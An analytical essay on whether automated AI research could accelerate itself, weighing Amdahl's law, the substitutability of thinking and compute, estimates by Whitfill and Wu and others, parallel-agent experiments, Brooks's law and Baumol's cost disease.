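AI research depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power, or compute, and a company can't get much more of it at short notice. In their 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others nevertheless predicted that AI would make this research hundreds of times faster.

In the forecast, a superhuman coder does any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply, and makes AI research as a whole 5 times faster. A superhuman AI researcher does the entire job of the best human researcher and makes research 25 times faster. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human one and makes research 250 times faster. Without AI's help or extra compute, people would need about 3.4 years to get from the first system to the second, 19 years to get from the second to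 the third, and another 95 to build an AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. Dividing each period by the speed-up at its start reduces the total from 117 years to less than two.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Steve Newman (2025) objected that research can speed up this much only if nearly every part of it does. Besides running experiments, researchers collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Newman imagined 200 such activities, ten of which AI hardly speeds up. If those ten make up 1 percent of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 100.

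*AI 2027* includes a reply to this kind of objection, which Newman quotes. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most twice as fast. But if the AI is very good at choosing experiments, the company learns more from each one, and the rate of progress can more than double. As in Shi's example of sorting, the extra gain comes from a better method, which Amdahl's law doesn't cover. Newman thought this reply worked for two activities but not for dozens, since brilliance at one won't make up for slowness at all the others. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them.

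A commenter on Newman's post had a stronger reply. By definition, the superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best people at the whole job, so no essential activity stays at human speed. If it did Newman's ten slow activities no better than a person but 30 times faster, the limit on the overall speedup would be 3,000 instead of 100. Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of these definitions. He still thought that the systems built along the way would be incompetent at some activities, and that many systems that chose experiments very quickly but badly might not be worth much. Working around such gaps takes high-level planning, which he expected AI to acquire late.

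That remaining point applies to uneven systems like today's. A faster mind in the strict sense is as good as a capable person at everything, so for such a mind the dispute is mainly about compute. The same commenter illustrated this with pure mathematics, assuming that it needs no computers. If somebody copied the thousand best mathematicians many times over and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, mathematics would surely advance more than 1,000 times faster. Anyone who argues that AI research would gain much less has to point to its need for experiments.

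### Thought and compute as separate inputs

A scientist who saves an hour on analysis can spend it at the bench, but an AI researcher who saves an hour can't turn it into an hour on a supercomputer. The CES formula for a worker who can choose new tasks therefore doesn't fit. The formula for two separate inputs is

R = (γC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)(kL)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where R is the research input, C is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of thinking at ordinary speed, and γ is the weight of compute. If we choose units so that C and L are both 1, R is also 1 before the speed-up, and the gain from thinking k times faster is

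gain = (γ + (1 − γ)k^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

In these units, 1 percent more compute raises research input by about γ percent. If the company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, γ also equals compute's share of its research spending.

When σ is 0.5, the gain is 1/(γ + (1 − γ)/k), which is Amdahl's formula with 1 − γ in place of f, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of software stages. As σ grows without limit, both exponents approach 1 and the gain approaches γ + (1 − γ)k, which has the form of Gustafson's law. The formula for movable time gave the same two expressions when σ was 0 and 2. More generally, when σ is at least 0.5, the new formula gives the same gain as the old one with 2 − 1/σ in place of σ.

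A σ below 0.5 gives a smaller gain than Amdahl's law, so it matches neither Amdahl's law nor Gustafson's. At a σ of 0, the gain is exactly 1. The extra thinking is useless because the computers are already busy and can't run any more experiments.

The table shows the gain for a k of 100. The last column uses the formula for movable time, with thinking taking 55 percent of the time at first:

| σ | Compute fixed, weight 0.45 | Compute fixed, weight two-thirds | Time movable, f = 0.55 |
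|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 41 | 20 | 69 |
| No limit | 55 | 34 | 100 |

So a quoted value of σ is useful only if we know which formula it belongs to. The gain also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. The figure of 0.45 is only an illustration, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. At a σ of 1, using two-thirds instead of 0.45 cuts the gain from 12.6 to 4.6.

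These formulas can test the speed-ups in *AI 2027*. Suppose progress is proportional to research input and compute has a weight of 0.45. Even if thinking took no time, a 5-fold gain would require a σ of at least 0.67, a 25-fold gain 0.80 and a 250-fold gain 0.87. Real systems would need a higher σ because their thinking takes time. The commenter on Newman's post credited the superhuman AI researcher with 900 times as much labour as the human staff, from 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed. With a k of 900, a 25-fold gain requires a σ of about 0.92. A 250-fold gain would require a k of about 23,000 even at a σ of 1. The forecast therefore holds only if thought can replace compute fairly well or the AI gets much more out of each experiment.

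The fast minds also need compute. *AI 2027* assumes that 5 percent of a company's compute would be enough to run its superhuman coders. That is a small sacrifice if σ is 0.5 or more, but if σ is 0 it would slightly slow research, because the company would give up experiments for thinking it couldn't use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. If OpenAI allocated its compute well, running this AI was worth more to it than the other uses of that compute.

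### Two estimates from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 firm-years of data (a firm-year is one company in one year) on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants the most research for its money should respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of the response depends on σ:

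ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

If σ is 1, a company doubles its compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0, its compute per employee stays the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the same price drop leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee, so compute and thought are strong substitutes.

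But experiments on AI have also grown. An idea that worked on a small model in 2016 may be useless for a much larger one in 2024, and testing it may require an experiment nearly as large as the company's best model. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the second input is the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can run. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which thought and experiments are strict complements.

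The same records can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of its old level, and the largest models come to need 100 times as many units. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that the company now spends a larger share of its research budget on compute. Measured per unit, compute became cheaper, so the larger share suggests that the company can use it in place of labor. Measured by the cost of a full-size experiment, compute became more expensive, so the same increase suggests that the company can't easily do without it.

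Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' models shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed drastically.

The data are weak in both cases. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of the compute used to train released models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute that year and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The estimates of σ are not affected if the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, but both could be far off if the true ratio changed over time.

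The second estimate is especially vulnerable because, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, and the estimate depends entirely on changes in the number of employees. That version also explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the variables it uses to explain research compute is training compute, from which Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute.

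The other figures involve guesswork too. The employee numbers include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was renting. When they used only the years since 2020, σ was 1.49 in the first version and −0.77 in the second. When they used only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, it was 2.30 and −0.01. Among their other checks, calculating the price of compute differently gave a σ of 0.89 in the first version. They describe that result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is on the other side of 1, though only by about one standard error.

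### Progress that feeds on itself

Whether σ is above or below 1 matters because AI research can improve the AI that does the research. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let the same computers run more of these AIs, which then find still better algorithms. In their model, algorithms improve at a speed of

θ × A^φ × R^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, R is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for people who duplicate each other's work.

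With compute fixed, the percentage growth of A keeps accelerating without limit under these conditions:

| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.45. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2. Each doubling of A eventually doubles the research input, and the percentage growth rate rises by 15 percent each time. If σ is exactly 1, the sum is 0.885, and the growth rate falls by 8 percent with each doubling. If σ is below 1, research input approaches a ceiling set by compute, so adding AI researchers eventually stops helping. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to start it accelerating. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

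A self-sustaining acceleration is therefore possible under the estimate of 2.58, while the estimate of −0.10 almost rules it out. But these conditions describe the long run. If σ is slightly below 1, research input can still increase greatly, and AI could become very different, before progress slows. With a compute weight of 0.45, the ceiling on research input is 2.2 times the original level at a σ of 0.5 and about 640 times at 0.89. With a k of 100, a σ of 0.89 gives a gain of 9.1, not much less than the 12.6 for a σ of 1.

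### Learning from small experiments

Thought can also save compute. Whitfill and Wu write the number of full-size experiments as

E = x × (research compute / compute for training a frontier model),

where a frontier model is one of the most advanced of its time. The factor x is at least 1 and describes how well researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If the company has as much compute for research as for training, it can run one full-size experiment. If a test at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run the equivalent of 1,000.

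Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x has no effect on their estimate of σ or on the conditions for acceleration. A faster mind might well increase x, though. It could spend months of its own time on planning one test, or examine every result of a small experiment instead of only the final score. If x rises tenfold while thinking becomes 100 times faster, the gains for a weight of 0.45 are:

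| σ | x unchanged | x ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 35 |
| 2.58 | 41 | 51 |

When thought and experiments are strong complements, nearly all of the gain comes from x. If x stays the same, the highest gain in the table is 31 times the lowest, but if x rises tenfold, it is only four times the lowest. So people who disagree about σ may actually be disagreeing about how much fast thinkers can learn from small tests.

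The commenter on Newman's post suggested that x could rise a great deal. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company is ten times better at using compute than the median one, and that an AI could be 100 times better than the best employee, which is twice that gap on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has measured this, and he asked whether such skill could go that high. The gain also depends on better judgement. A faster mind of human quality would have to reach the same judgement by thinking for longer, and some researchers would probably not make the best researcher's choices even after a year of thought.

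Another commenter compared slow experiments to evolution. People built aeroplanes far heavier than any bird without waiting millions of years, because they used only methods that worked within a few years. Similarly, an AI might train very small models very quickly and keep whatever also worked in large ones. Newman replied that an AI might learn from small models how to improve some abilities but not others that matter.

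Some evidence supports his doubt. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose findings Tadepalli uses, retrained old kinds of language model with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model contributed a factor of about 2,700, and changes whose benefit is the same at every size contributed a factor of only 2.6. A researcher who ran only small tests could easily have undervalued the most important inventions, though a careful one might have noticed the benefit growing across several small sizes and extrapolated it. x describes that kind of skill, so we can't tell from this finding how high x can go.

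A company might also reduce the compute each experiment needs by not building larger models for a while. Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments, because they improve the frontier model and the experiments by the same factor. This is reasonable if the company puts every efficiency gain into a more capable model. If it held the model's capability constant, each efficiency gain would let it run more experiments on the same computers. Compute would then limit research much less, at least until the company wanted a more capable model again.

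### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Tadepalli models a limit closer to the one Newman first described. In this model, AI can do a share α of all research tasks, and only people can do the rest. The model separates progress in capability, which is the share α, from progress in efficiency, which is the amount of work a unit of compute supplies on the tasks AI can do. A mind that becomes faster on the same hardware, with no new abilities, is more efficient but no more capable.

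When L human researchers work alongside unlimited AI labour, their research input can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ now describes how readily one research task replaces another and is below 1. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so this is the same ceiling as for a worker who can choose new tasks. At a σ of 0 it is Amdahl's limit. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, 1,000 researchers can achieve at most as much as 10,000 could without AI. At a σ of 0.5, the limit is 100,000. For Newman's case, in which 1 percent of the work remains for people, the limit on the gain is 100 at a σ of 0 and about 134,000 at the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses.

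The supply of AI labour sets a second limit. If the computers can do the work of 9,000 researchers and the company employs 1,000, their combined labour can't exceed that of 10,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI has learned. Learning more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Tadepalli concludes that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

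The test is whether the relevant quantity more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles. For efficiency, that quantity is the work the AI does per unit of compute. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, the quantity is the human limit in the formula above. Using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes in half of its attempts, he gets 3.45.

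Both figures are very uncertain. The estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent a year to a factor of 3.2 a year. The capability figure depends on how common very long research tasks are, which he infers from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. When he varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations, 49 percent of the simulations met both conditions. He warns that this share is not the probability of a runaway acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing σ would remove only 2 percent.

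This does not show that σ hardly matters. Without a direct estimate for research tasks, Tadepalli assumed that σ lies between 0 and 0.83. More importantly, the model includes compute for running the AI researchers but not for experiments. It shows that reserving a few tasks for people need not prevent an acceleration, but it does not show whether a shortage of experiments would.

Newman wanted a list of everything that goes into AI research and how much AI speeds up each part. Anthropic now has such a list, with its work on models sorted into 378 categories and weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that the company has published only the totals.

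### How much each better model helps

Cunningham and colleagues study recursive self-improvement. Because people use that term in so many ways, they instead define a "self-sustaining acceleration", which needs no growth in people, compute or other outside inputs. They try to avoid the question of how thought and compute combine by asking how much research productivity rises when a company's AI becomes slightly more capable.

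Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1 percent increase in research. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much better algorithms increase a model's capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points. The third is how much research effort rises for each point on the index, which has to be about 15 percent for the product to exceed 1.

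Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Anthropic's engineers no uplift and recent models make them four times as productive, as Anthropic staff reported in a survey, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers would imply 6 percent per point. The uplift over the whole period would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

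This method has the advantage that its measurements already reflect any shortage of compute, as long as they cover the whole research process. The survey covers only the staff's own productivity, which is another reason to think 9 percent is too high. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, so today's effect could be much larger than the average since early 2025.

The effect could also shrink later. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and no further progress on that process would help. This is Amdahl's law applied to the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts, in which research accelerates until it uses up the easy improvements.

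In a later paper they co-wrote, Whitfill and Wu consider their own two estimates inconclusive. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their calibration very loose and a first draft. The 15 percent threshold seems to me a useful target for measurement, though its exact value will probably change.

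### Measuring σ by experiment

A company could estimate σ most directly by giving its teams random amounts of researchers' time and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but admit that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask the company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

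The answers would reveal σ through a simple comparison. If σ is 1, the gain from doubling both equals the gain from doubling researchers multiplied by the gain from doubling compute. If the two inputs are complements, doubling both gives more than that product, and if they are substitutes, it gives less. The formula for separate inputs, again with a compute weight of 0.45, predicts these gains in research input:

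| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | The two gains multiplied | Twice both | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2.58 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 2.15 | 2 | 5.1 |

A manager would have to tell a gain of 38 percent from one of 46 percent to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1. Few people could guess that accurately about a situation they have never been in. But for a mind that thinks 100 times faster, the gain would be 2.2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 12.6-fold if σ is 1.

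The last column shows that larger changes are easier to tell apart. A company can't give a randomly chosen team ten times as many human researchers, but it could give one ten times as much AI labour without changing its compute for experiments. The trial's result would apply only to models of the current size. Whitfill and Wu's estimates disagree because nobody knows whether larger models need proportionally larger experiments, so the company would have to repeat the trial as its models grew.

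## Many copies compared with one faster mind

A hundred copies of a mind and one mind that runs 100 times faster both supply 100 hours of thinking in every hour of clock time. The formula for AI research with a fixed stock of compute multiplies the number of thinkers by their speed, so it gives the same result for both. But a chess player who thinks 100 times faster can finish a game sooner, while a hundred players taking turns at the board can't, because each move depends on the last.

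Suppose that 20 of the 60 hours of thinking in the research project are serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. The other 40 hours divide evenly among any number of copies, and the bench work still takes 40 hours. With 100 copies, the project takes 20 + 40/100 + 40 = 60.4 hours, a gain of 1.66. The faster mind speeds up the serial thinking too, so the project still takes only 40.6 hours, a gain of 2.46. In Amdahl's formula, f is 0.4 for the copies and 0.6 for the faster mind.

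| Who does the thinking | Clock time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at ordinary speed | 60.4 hours | 1.66 |
| Unlimited copies at ordinary speed | 60 hours | 1.67 |
| One mind, 3 times faster | 60 hours | 1.67 |
| 30 copies, each 30 times faster | 40.7 hours | 2.46 |
| One mind, 100 times faster | 40.6 hours | 2.46 |

In this project, thinking three times faster speeds up the work as much as any number of copies could. Copies do much better if the project can grow. In 100 hours of clock time, they could do the 20 hours of serial thinking, wait 40 hours for the bench work and use the other 40 hours to do 4,000 hours of divisible thinking, such as reading papers. Their gain would be 40.6, compared with 60.4 for the faster mind.

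A faster mind can also imitate copies by doing each copy's share in turn, but copies can't imitate a faster mind. Amdahl preferred fast single processors for much the same reason. Copies are easier to get, though. A company with more chips can run more copies, but it needs better chips or a different design to make one copy think faster. AI companies also charge extra for faster answers from the same model.

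### Brooks's law

The 60.4 hours include no time for communication between the copies. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Part of the reason is that a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* states Brooks's law as communication growing with the square of the team's size.

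Suppose each copy spends one minute reading a note from every other copy. With 100 copies, each one spends 99 minutes reading and only 24 minutes on its share of the divisible thinking, and the project takes about 62 hours. The project finishes fastest with about 49 copies, in 61.6 hours, and each copy beyond that delays it.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar turning point among AI agents. They had teams of one to 32 agents develop eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. In most cases, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Total tokens, however, kept rising with team size. The result is weak evidence that eight is the best team size, because using fewer tokens per agent could simply mean that each agent did less, and the measure doesn't include the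 quality of the software.

### The penalty for duplicated research

Growth models usually allow for wasted effort by raising research input to a power λ below 1, as Whitfill and Wu did in their equation for algorithms. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times faster. The economist Trammell (2026) explains why research needs this penalty in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the workers, machines and materials can always double the output of goods, because the same process can be repeated, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

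One faster mind has no colleagues whose work it could duplicate, so in principle the penalty for duplicated work should apply to the number of thinkers, L, and not to their speed, k. Research effort would then be k × L^λ instead of (kL)^λ. The commenter on Newman's post counted 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed as 900 times the labour. If λ is 0.5, that labour produces 30 times the original research effort when the penalty applies to both factors, and 164 times when it applies only to the number of workers. The second figure may be too high, because some estimates of λ also reflect a shortage of compute, which would limit a faster mind as well.

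A single λ for teams of every size is also implausible. With a λ of 0.4, 1,000 researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times faster, which seems far too little for a whole company. The same λ implies that going from 100 researchers to 1,000 multiplies progress by 2.5, which is much more plausible. The penalty is probably milder in small groups than in large ones.

However low λ is, though, the formula puts no limit on the speed of progress, so it implies that a company with enough researchers could make a century of progress in an afternoon. To make progress 1,000 times faster, the company would need a million times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and about 32 million times as many if it is 0.4.

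### A ceiling that better tools can raise

Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

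In Trammell's model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the most effort that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls these tools *parallelization technology*. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator of the factory's production line, which engineers could use to test many changes at once. Better tools would raise the limit, but developing them is itself a research problem.

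Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to use them. Automation could reverse that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether better AI could speed up AI research enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Trammell's model, the answer also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

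Whitfill and Wu's equation can illustrate his three cases. With the earlier values of 0.5 for φ and 0.7 for λ, and with thought and compute as substitutes, each doubling of the algorithms' quality doubles the research input and raises the growth rate by 15 percent. Once research input has reached the ceiling, the growth rate depends on how far the ceiling rises with each doubling:

| How fast the ceiling rises | What follows, according to Trammell | Example: rise in the ceiling per doubling | Change in growth rate per doubling |
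|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The same acceleration as in the usual models | 100% or more | +15% |
| More slowly than research input, but faster than ideas get harder to find | A slower acceleration | 80% | +7% |
| Just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty | Steady growth, perhaps faster than before automation | 64% | 0 |

The usual evidence for an acceleration is that algorithms have improved faster than the research input behind them has grown. Trammell accepts that this is informative, because if algorithms had improved more slowly than the input grew, his model would also rule out an acceleration. But he argues that it can't settle the question without an estimate of how quickly the ceiling rises, which researchers have barely studied.

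### Slow experiments and crowds of thinkers

Trammell gives two reasons why a ceiling exists in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, because training a model involves a long sequence of computations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens a single run. A company also could not try every possible model at once. If a model had ten trillion parameters and each could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

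The other reason is that thinkers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Faster thought mainly relieves the second problem. Ten minds that each think ten times faster supply as much thinking as 100 ordinary copies, but they form only 45 pairs instead of 4,950. They also spend less clock time thinking between experiments. The experiments, like the 40 hours at the bench, take as long as before. AI research is a partial exception, since faster chips might speed up both the AI researcher and its training runs.

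AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records, so Trammell thinks automating research could give the ceiling a large one-time boost. But because the copies are similar, they tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A single faster mind has the same weakness, so a varied group can have an advantage that speed doesn't provide. Today's AI copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size, though Trammell expects developers could eventually make them more varied.

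### When the surroundings speed up too

When minds speed up, their experiments stay slow only if they take place outside the computer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no gain, because a conversation or an experiment takes as long as before by their own clocks. If they can observe the real world, they see everything there slow down.

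Suppose the research project takes place in such a world, with a simulated bench and technician. At 100 times normal speed, the project takes one hour of outside time, a gain of 100. Amdahl's law sets no limit here because the whole project speeds up (f = 1). The researchers inside still spend 100 hours on it. The gain is useful only if simulated samples behave like real ones, and nobody can yet simulate them well enough for much of biology.

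If the extra computing power adds inhabitants instead, no individual thinks faster. Hutter accepts that a larger society may produce more inventions per year, but he sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

Hutter points out that speeding up a mind but not its surroundings is equivalent to slowing the surroundings down. The mind receives less information per hour of its own time and has longer to think about each piece. He expects it to make better decisions as a result, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

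He also points out that a person with very slow colleagues would get more done if the colleagues sped up. The faster mind in the research project is in that position. Doubling its speed from 100 to 200 times would shorten the project from 40.6 hours to 40.3, while doubling the speed of the bench work would shorten it to 20.6.

### Experiments with growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes measuring how much research can happen in parallel by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of further progress. Researchers could see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination software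 raises that limit.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using up to 100 agents on 12 problems. The problems ranged from speeding up programs for graphics processors to writing formal mathematical proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result.

Agents that worked independently soon stopped adding much. Fifty of them achieved between 81 and 100 percent of the improvement that 100 did. Statistics explains most of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N attempts is on average about this far above the mean:

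| Independent attempts | Best result, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

For large N, the figure is roughly √(2 ln N), which eventually grows more slowly than N^λ for any positive λ. In research, λ could still be positive, because a test score doesn't measure progress and researchers don't work in complete isolation.

Wang and colleagues also let agents share notes on a forum. Ten teams of ten scored 27 percent higher on average than 100 independent agents. On a proof task, the best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best of 100 independent agents. A single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four problems where the researchers tried both sizes. Teammates tended to copy each other. In one run, an agent found a new best solution, and six of its eight teammates resubmitted it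 within ten minutes.

This resembles Trammell's ceiling, but the evidence is thin. Each size of large team had only one to five runs, and in the two largest sizes the forum's index listed only new and unread posts. A better forum might have raised the ceiling, as better coordination tools do in Trammell's model. Adding a manager worsened the results on the three problems where Wang and colleagues made the comparison, because the other agents had to wait for its instructions. A manager that thought much faster would presumably have delayed them less.

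In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found a similar flattening in machine-learning competitions. After 24 hours, one agent did better than 57 percent of human entrants on average, four agents better than 71 percent and eight better than 72 percent. Eight agents that shared nothing improved quickly, then levelled off at the performance a single agent eventually reached. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results of the agents that did share, and it predicts near-perfect performance in any length of time if there are enough agents. But they chose a formula with that property before fitting it, so the prediction isn't evidence against a ceiling.

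Each of those agents also had its own graphics processor. Similarly, each agent in *ENPIRE* (2026) had its own robot, and the paper reports that the robots learned a task in much less clock time as the number of agents grew. These results show the benefit of copying the equipment along with the agents. A single faster mind might get much of that benefit by running all the robots itself.

Splitting information among agents also reduces performance. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared groups in which each agent held part of the information needed for a task with a single agent that had all of it. Pairs had success rates 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's. For groups of 50, the reduction was 80 to 100 percent on the harder tasks. A faster mind that can hold all the information avoids this loss.

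But today's agents often make poor use of extra thinking time. Wang and colleagues found that, on one of their problems, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours scored 5.4 points higher than one. The longer session doubled the time for tools as well as for thinking, so an agent that only thought twice as fast for six hours would probably have gained at most 0.7 points.

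In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four independent agents on the same total budget. If tools took no time, this would be like comparing one mind that thinks four times faster with four copies. On a programming contest problem, the four agents scored 21 percent higher on average. They also did better on two other problems, but had no advantage in improving the training of nanochat, a small language model like the one Trammell suggests.

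The single agent got stuck because its record of past attempts made it cautious, and its edits shrank from about 100 lines to a few. Tan and colleagues then tried keeping only the best solution so far and starting a new session from it. On the contest problem, a stuck agent's score rose by 1.6 percent when it carried on as before, and by 4.5 percent at about half the cost when it restarted this way. A faster agent could also restart whenever it got stuck, or make four fresh attempts in a row in the time that four slower copies need for one each.

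## The United States economy and Baumol's cost disease

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes a possible future with billions of virtual research assistants, each running 100 times faster than a person. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks such assistants could eventually transform the US economy, but expects the change to take decades. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. His explanation builds on an argument that William Baumol published in 1967.

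### Chairs and concerts

Suppose an economy has only two kinds of worker. Each factory worker makes ten chairs a day. Musicians play in string quartets, Baumol's best-known example, and each concert takes four musicians one day, including rehearsal. Everyone earns $100 a day, so the labour for a chair costs $10 and the labour for a concert costs $400.

Productivity in the factories grows by 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 24 years. By then the factories can pay $200 a day and still make chairs for $10 each. A concert still needs four musicians for a day, and concert halls have to pay them about as much as the factories would, or they would leave to make chairs. A concert therefore costs $800, the price of 80 chairs instead of 40, although the musicians are as good at their work as before.

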